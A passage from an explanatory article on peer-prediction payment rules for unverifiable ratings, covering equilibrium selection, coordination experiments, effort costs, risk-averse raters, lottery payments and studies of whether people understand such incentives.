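| Correlated Agreement, signs estimated | Any number | Many, if pairs differ | No, with enough data on each pair | The same, approximately |
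| Shannon mutual information | Any number | Unlimited | No | All combinations |
| Determinant mechanism | Any number, the same for both raters | At least twice the number of answers | No | All combinations, but with no reward for honesty if the determinant is zero |
| Matching agreement, signs known | Any number | At least two | No | All combinations, even if raters choose their reports jointly |
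| Bayesian truth serum | Any number | One, plus a prediction | They must share the same beliefs | All equilibria, with unlimited raters per task |

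## Whether people would play the best-paid equilibrium

Raters may not be honest even if a proof shows that honesty pays more than other equilibria. Each rater chooses on her own, usually without talking to the others. If every rater is certain that all the others will say Yes, each does best by saying Yes too, even if they all know that honesty would pay everyone more.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

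In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. Under the first, payoff dominance, rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one. The second, risk dominance, takes account of what a player loses if the others don't do what she expects. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one that pays best when the other player is equally likely to choose either.

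In the earlier example of two friends and two cafés, both criteria select the good café. But suppose the bad café has good newspapers, so a visit there is worth 1.5 with or without the other friend. A visit to the good café is still worth 2 together and 0 alone. Meeting at the good café is payoff-dominant, but a friend who has no idea where the other will go expects 1 from the good café and 1.5 from the bad one, so the bad café is risk-dominant. She should go to the good café only if she is more than 75% sure of meeting her friend there.

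Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict. Harsanyi later changed his mind and relied on risk dominance.

In the laboratory, people don't always reach the better equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 students to choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times her own number. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whichever number that is. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, but only $0.70 if everyone chose 1. However, a student who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if anyone else chose 1, while a student who chose 1 was sure of $0.70.

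Seven groups totaling 107 students played ten rounds and learned their group's lowest number after each one. In the first round, 31% chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the last round, 72% chose 1, and the lowest number in every group was 1. The students understood their own payoffs. They were uncertain only about what the others would choose, as Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. Group size mattered a lot, and most pairs reached 7 when the same two students played together repeatedly.

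This game is harsher than the square root rule, because a single cautious student lowers everyone's pay. Under the square root rule, a customer's pay depends on one peer at a time, and the prices adjust to how other customers report. We can calculate how many customers must be honest for honesty to be worthwhile.

### When only some raters are honest

Suppose some customers are honest, the rest always say Yes, and the two groups are spread randomly among the handymen. With an unlimited number of tasks, a customer whose handyman was late still expects 1.29 from an honest No, however few of the others are honest. If one customer in ten is honest, her chance of matching on No is a tenth of what it would be if everyone were. But both customers in a pair have to be honest to agree on No, so these agreements are a hundred times rarer, the popularity index of No is a tenth as large, and the reward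 for matching on No is ten times higher.

A false Yes never earns more than 1 here, so in the limit honesty is the better choice as long as any customers are honest. "Always Yes" remains an equilibrium only because a customer who says No when nobody else does can't match anyone.

With a limited number of tasks, the platform may find no agreements on No. The table shows the results for 1,000 other handymen and K = 1.

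| Share of honest customers | Expected agreements on No | Expected reward for an honest No | Expected reward for a false Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31.6 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

When 5% of customers are honest, there is a 73% chance that no pair agrees on No, which makes its price zero. A customer who expects so few honest peers should say Yes, and if everyone reasons this way, the remaining honest customers will switch to Yes too. The tipping point is about a third with 100 other handymen, 11% with 1,000 and 3.5% with 10,000, so having more tasks makes honesty easier to reach as well as making prices more accurate.

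We can apply the risk-dominance test by assuming that half of the others are honest and half always say Yes. Honesty passes easily with 1,000 handymen. With ten, honesty is still an equilibrium, but it fails the test because an honest No earns 0.19 and a false Yes earns 0.90.

Risk dominance doesn't help against raters who coordinate on a visible feature. If half of all customers are honest and half choose their answers by whether the handyman's identity number is even or odd, the honest customers earn 0.98 on average and the others earn 1.31.

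### The cost of looking

Honest reporting is harder to achieve when it takes effort, because students can give every essay the same grade without reading any. Take the earlier student, who values the effort of reading an essay at 10 cents. With many essays, reading raises her average reward by 0.16 × K if all her classmates read too, but by only 0.11 × K if half of them give every essay the most common grade, and by 0.08 × K if almost all of them do. The teacher therefore has to set K higher if she expects fewer students to read.

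| What the teacher wants | K has to be above |
|---|---|
| Honest grading is an equilibrium | 63 cents |
| Honest grading pays more than everyone giving the same grade unread | 87 cents |
| Honest grading is best when half of the class doesn't read | 90 cents |
| Honest grading is best however few others read, as long as some do | $1.25 |

At K = $1, honest grading satisfies both of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria when we compare it with giving every essay the most common grade. But a student who thinks that fewer than about a third of her classmates read the essays is still better off not reading them. Setting rewards at twice the minimum needed for an equilibrium removes this problem, at roughly twice the cost.

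### Rare rewards and cautious raters

The calculations so far assume that raters care only about their average pay. Many people prefer a smaller but more likely reward. If everyone else is honest, a customer whose handyman was late has a 46% chance of earning 2.81 by saying No and a 54% chance of earning 1.32 by saying Yes.

Economists often model caution by assuming that a person's satisfaction with her pay equals the pay raised to some power below 1. If the power is below about 0.22, this customer prefers to say Yes. That is extreme caution, since someone with a power of 0.22 would accept about $4 instead of a coin toss for $100. A customer who likes risk could also misreport, because with a power above about 1.8 she would say No for the chance of the bigger reward even if her handyman was on time.

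It takes much less caution to make people hide a rarer answer. In the earlier question about damage, with accurate prices, a customer who saw damage has a 10% chance of earning 31.6 if she reports it and a 90% chance of earning about 1 if she hides it. Honesty earns her more than three times as much on average, but she will hide the damage if her power is below about 0.64. A customer who would take $25 instead of a coin toss for $100 has a power of 0.5, so she would hide it.

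Luck matters less to raters who do many tasks, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across a hundred essays. A homeowner who rates one handyman doesn't get this averaging, but she has little reason to be cautious if the sums are small compared with her income.

Raters may also have reasons other than caution not to maximise their average pay. Students may care about their letter grade rather than the score behind it, and some platforms pay a bonus only to workers whose score passes a threshold. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for rules that work for all such people. They require that, when the peer is honest, no strategy gives a rater a better chance of scoring at least t than honesty does, whatever the value of t. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however much each increase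 matters to them.

According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing mechanism meets this condition without strong assumptions about the signals. Output agreement meets it when, whatever signal a rater sees, her peer most likely saw the same one, because a single comparison has only two possible scores. The peer truth serum does not meet it because a rater is most likely to earn the highest reward by always giving the rarest answer.

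The same argument applies to the square root rule. An honest customer earns the high reward for No on 12.6% of visits, while one who always says No earns it on 27.5%. If the platform paid a bonus only to people who had earned 2.81 on a particular visit, always saying No would be the best strategy.

One remedy is to pay raters by lottery. The platform rescales a rater's score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest possible scores, and the result is her chance of winning a fixed prize. Since she can only win or lose, she wants the highest chance of winning, which means the highest average score. Miller and colleagues already suggested such lotteries for cautious raters, and Zhang and colleagues prove that they work for any rater who prefers more pay to less.

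The lottery weakens the connection between a rater's work and her reward. With 1,000 other handymen and K = 1, the highest price under the square root rule is about 31.6. An honest customer would therefore win the prize on about 3.5% of visits, while a customer who always said Yes when the others were honest would win on 3.0%. It would take a very large number of visits to tell the two customers apart by their winnings.

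Zhang and colleagues measure this problem by a rule's *sensitivity*, which is the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. They recover some of the lost sensitivity by splitting a rater's tasks into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

They also propose a rule called enforced agreement for questions with two answers. The platform decides in advance how many times each answer should appear. If the quota is five Yes and five No, and a rater says Yes eight times, the platform changes three of her Yes reports, chosen at random, to No. It then pays her for the share of tasks on which she matches her peer. She can't gain by saying Yes more often than the quota allows, because the platform will change the extra reports. Honesty satisfies the stronger condition as long as receiving a signal makes it more likely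 that her peer received the same one. In simulations with two answers, enforced agreement was usually more sensitive than the other rules that satisfy this condition. With three or more answers, it makes honesty best only on average.

All these repairs assume an honest peer, so they make honesty a safer equilibrium for cautious people but don't make others more likely to be honest.

### An experiment with candy

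In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled experiment on whether people reach the honest equilibrium under peer prediction. They told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a story about Halloween, in which several children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. The sweets are M&M's and gummy bears, with 20% M&M's at one type of house and 70% at the other. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child according to what all of them claim.

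The workers played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each earned $1 for taking part plus a bonus equal to the average reward per round. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules based on a design by Jurca and Faltings, all of which make honesty an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Pay if all claim M&M's | Pay if all claim gummy bears | Average pay if all are honest | Games that ended at the honest equilibrium |
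|---|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's pay best | $1.50 | $1.20 | $0.91 | About 5% |
| Both answers pay the same | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.98 | Under 4% |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.90 | None |
| Identical claims pay badly | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.50 | None |

Under the rule that paid best for M&M's, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. These players moved towards the best-paid equilibrium, which supports the idea that higher pay attracts people, but that equilibrium wasn't the honest one. When both answers paid the same, 36% of games settled on gummy bears, apparently because players noticed that gummy bears were slightly more common.

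The rule that paid badly for identical claims is closest to the square root rule, because it paid more for honesty than for everyone giving the same answer. It deterred identical claims, with fewer than 2% of games ending with everyone claiming M&M's and none with everyone claiming gummy bears. But no game reached the honest equilibrium, and only 16% of players were honest throughout.

The players had a good reason not to be honest under this rule. They earned $0.57 per round on average, more than the $0.50 they would have expected from honesty. For example, if three players claimed M&M's and one claimed gummy bears, the three earned $1.50 each and the fourth earned $0.10, an average of $1.15. These claims aren't an equilibrium, since the fourth player could earn $0.15 by joining the others, but players who repeat a game can profit from patterns that aren't equilibria of a single round.

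Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat $0.90 per round to play alone, and two thirds were honest in every round. They conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour. People given a payment table have a reason to look for a profitable strategy, while people paid a flat fee have no reason to think about anything but the question. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that multiple equilibria may explain part of the result.

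The experiment made it easy for players to coordinate, since they faced the same few people for many rounds and could watch what they did. A handyman's customers usually don't meet or see one another's reports before submitting their own. The players also received their signals without any effort, so the experiment didn't test whether payments would persuade someone to do work such as reading an essay. Gao and colleagues suggest testing tasks that take more effort and matching players with new peers in every round.

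A different 2014 experiment, by Boi Faltings, Pearl Pu and Bao Duy Tran, had a more positive result. Simple payments for agreement encouraged effort, and workers did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, suggest this was because the task had many possible answers, which made it harder for workers to guess which one the others would choose.

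### Simulations of learning

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes also used simulations to study what would happen if raters learned from experience instead of calculating an equilibrium. In their model, known as replicator dynamics, the share of people who use a strategy grows when that strategy earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. For a strategy k,

growth rate of k's share = pay from k − average pay

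The starting shares determine where the population ends up. The starting points that lead to honesty form its *basin of attraction*, and the larger this basin is, the less people's initial behavior matters.

To make the simulations realistic, they estimated generating models for 104 questions from 325,523 peer assessments in 17 online courses. They acknowledge that this assumes the students reported honestly. They then ran the simulations from 100 random starting points for each question and mechanism, with strategies that included always giving one answer, grading too generously and merging neighbouring grades.

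Output agreement did badly, as did Miller and colleagues' peer prediction. In one two-answer example, output agreement could end with everyone giving the same answer even when more than half of the population started out honest. Jurca and Faltings' design for two-answer questions, in which identical reports are not an equilibrium, did little better, because almost everyone still ended up giving the same answer.

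Mechanisms that compare agreement across tasks did much better. With two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism led to honesty from every starting point that included some honest people. Correlated Agreement was among the most robust mechanisms for the course questions. The logarithmic peer truth serum matched it in theory, but only when very many people rated each task. With three peer raters, which is more typical of an online course, it did considerably worse.

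The simulations did not include the square root rule, but we can apply the same model to the handymen using the earlier calculation for a mixed population. With unlimited tasks, as long as some customers are honest, they earn more than those who always give the same answer, so their share keeps growing. With 1,000 other handymen, honesty spreads among customers who always say Yes only if more than about 11% start out honest. If finding the answer takes effort, the threshold is higher.

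In replicator dynamics, people gradually copy strategies that pay more, but a homeowner who rates one handyman a year has little opportunity to learn. The model fits regular workers on a labelling platform better. It also leaves out chance differences in pay, which could easily keep someone who has done only a few tasks from noticing that one strategy pays slightly more.

### Whether people understand the payments

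Raters can respond to a payment rule only if they roughly understand what it rewards. Kamble and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 223 Mechanical Turk workers, but they used the inverse-frequency rule instead of the square root rule. They compared it with a more complicated rule by Radanovic and Faltings.

Each worker advised a fictional student, Sam, who was grading the same essay as a classmate, Lisa. In one version, Sam thinks the essay deserves an A, expects 20% of all essays to get an A, and thinks there is a 40% chance that Lisa will also give this one an A. Under the inverse-frequency rule, a match on A pays a bonus of $5 and a match on B pays $1.25. Sam therefore expects $2.00 from an honest A and $0.75 from a false B, although Lisa is more likely to give a B.

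Under the comparison rule, the platform finds two graders of other essays who gave the same grade as Sam, and looks at what their partners reported. Sam gets a bonus if Lisa's grade matches the first partner's and a penalty if the two partners' grades match each other.

Because workers tend to assume that honesty is the right answer, Kamble and colleagues showed some of them a reversed version in which the rewards became penalties, so the best advice was to lie. Workers earned 30 cents for taking part and another 30 cents for a correct answer with a reasonable explanation.

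| Rule | Correct answers when honesty paid best | Correct answers when lying paid best |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-frequency rule | 80% of 61 workers | 53% of 53 workers |
| Comparison rule | 50% of 60 workers | 59% of 49 workers |

Only the workers who saw the inverse-frequency rule in its normal form did clearly better than the 50% correct answers expected from tossing a coin. Reversing that rule's payments reduced the share who recommended honesty from 80% to 47%, so a preference for honesty alone does not explain their answers. With the comparison rule, the share fell only from 50% to 41%, so those workers seem to have given the payments little attention or misunderstood them.

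Across both versions, 68% of workers answered correctly under the inverse-frequency rule and 54% under the comparison rule. Kamble and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for this difference, while a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.04. These results are reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the simpler rule is easier to understand.

The experiment doesn't show which equilibrium people would choose, because workers were told to assume that every other grader was honest, and real raters can't be sure of that. The square root rule might be about as easy to explain, since it also pays for matches and sets an amount for each answer, but its popularity index is less familiar than an answer's share of reports.

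### Other tests of payments for unverifiable answers

A few studies have used related payments outside such games. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. More of them admitted to these when the survey used the Bayesian truth serum than in a control group. People rarely confess to misconduct they haven't committed, so the higher rate suggests that the psychologists answered more honestly, but not that they had worked out the equilibrium.

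*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) used an online opinion-poll platform to compare peer-prediction payments with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The two performed about equally well.

Lehmann reports a randomised trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues of a method called reciprocal scoring, with 1,284 people and ten forecasting questions. The organisers told one group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of proven forecasters. This group's answers were significantly more accurate than those of people who had no reward for accuracy. But the group was trying to match experts they may well have thought knew the truth, while Ann has to match another customer who knows no more than she does.

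Overall, Lehmann finds sparse and weak evidence that such mechanisms make people more truthful, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, since incentives that people don't understand can't work as intended. He recommends designing simpler mechanisms and testing them on a large scale.
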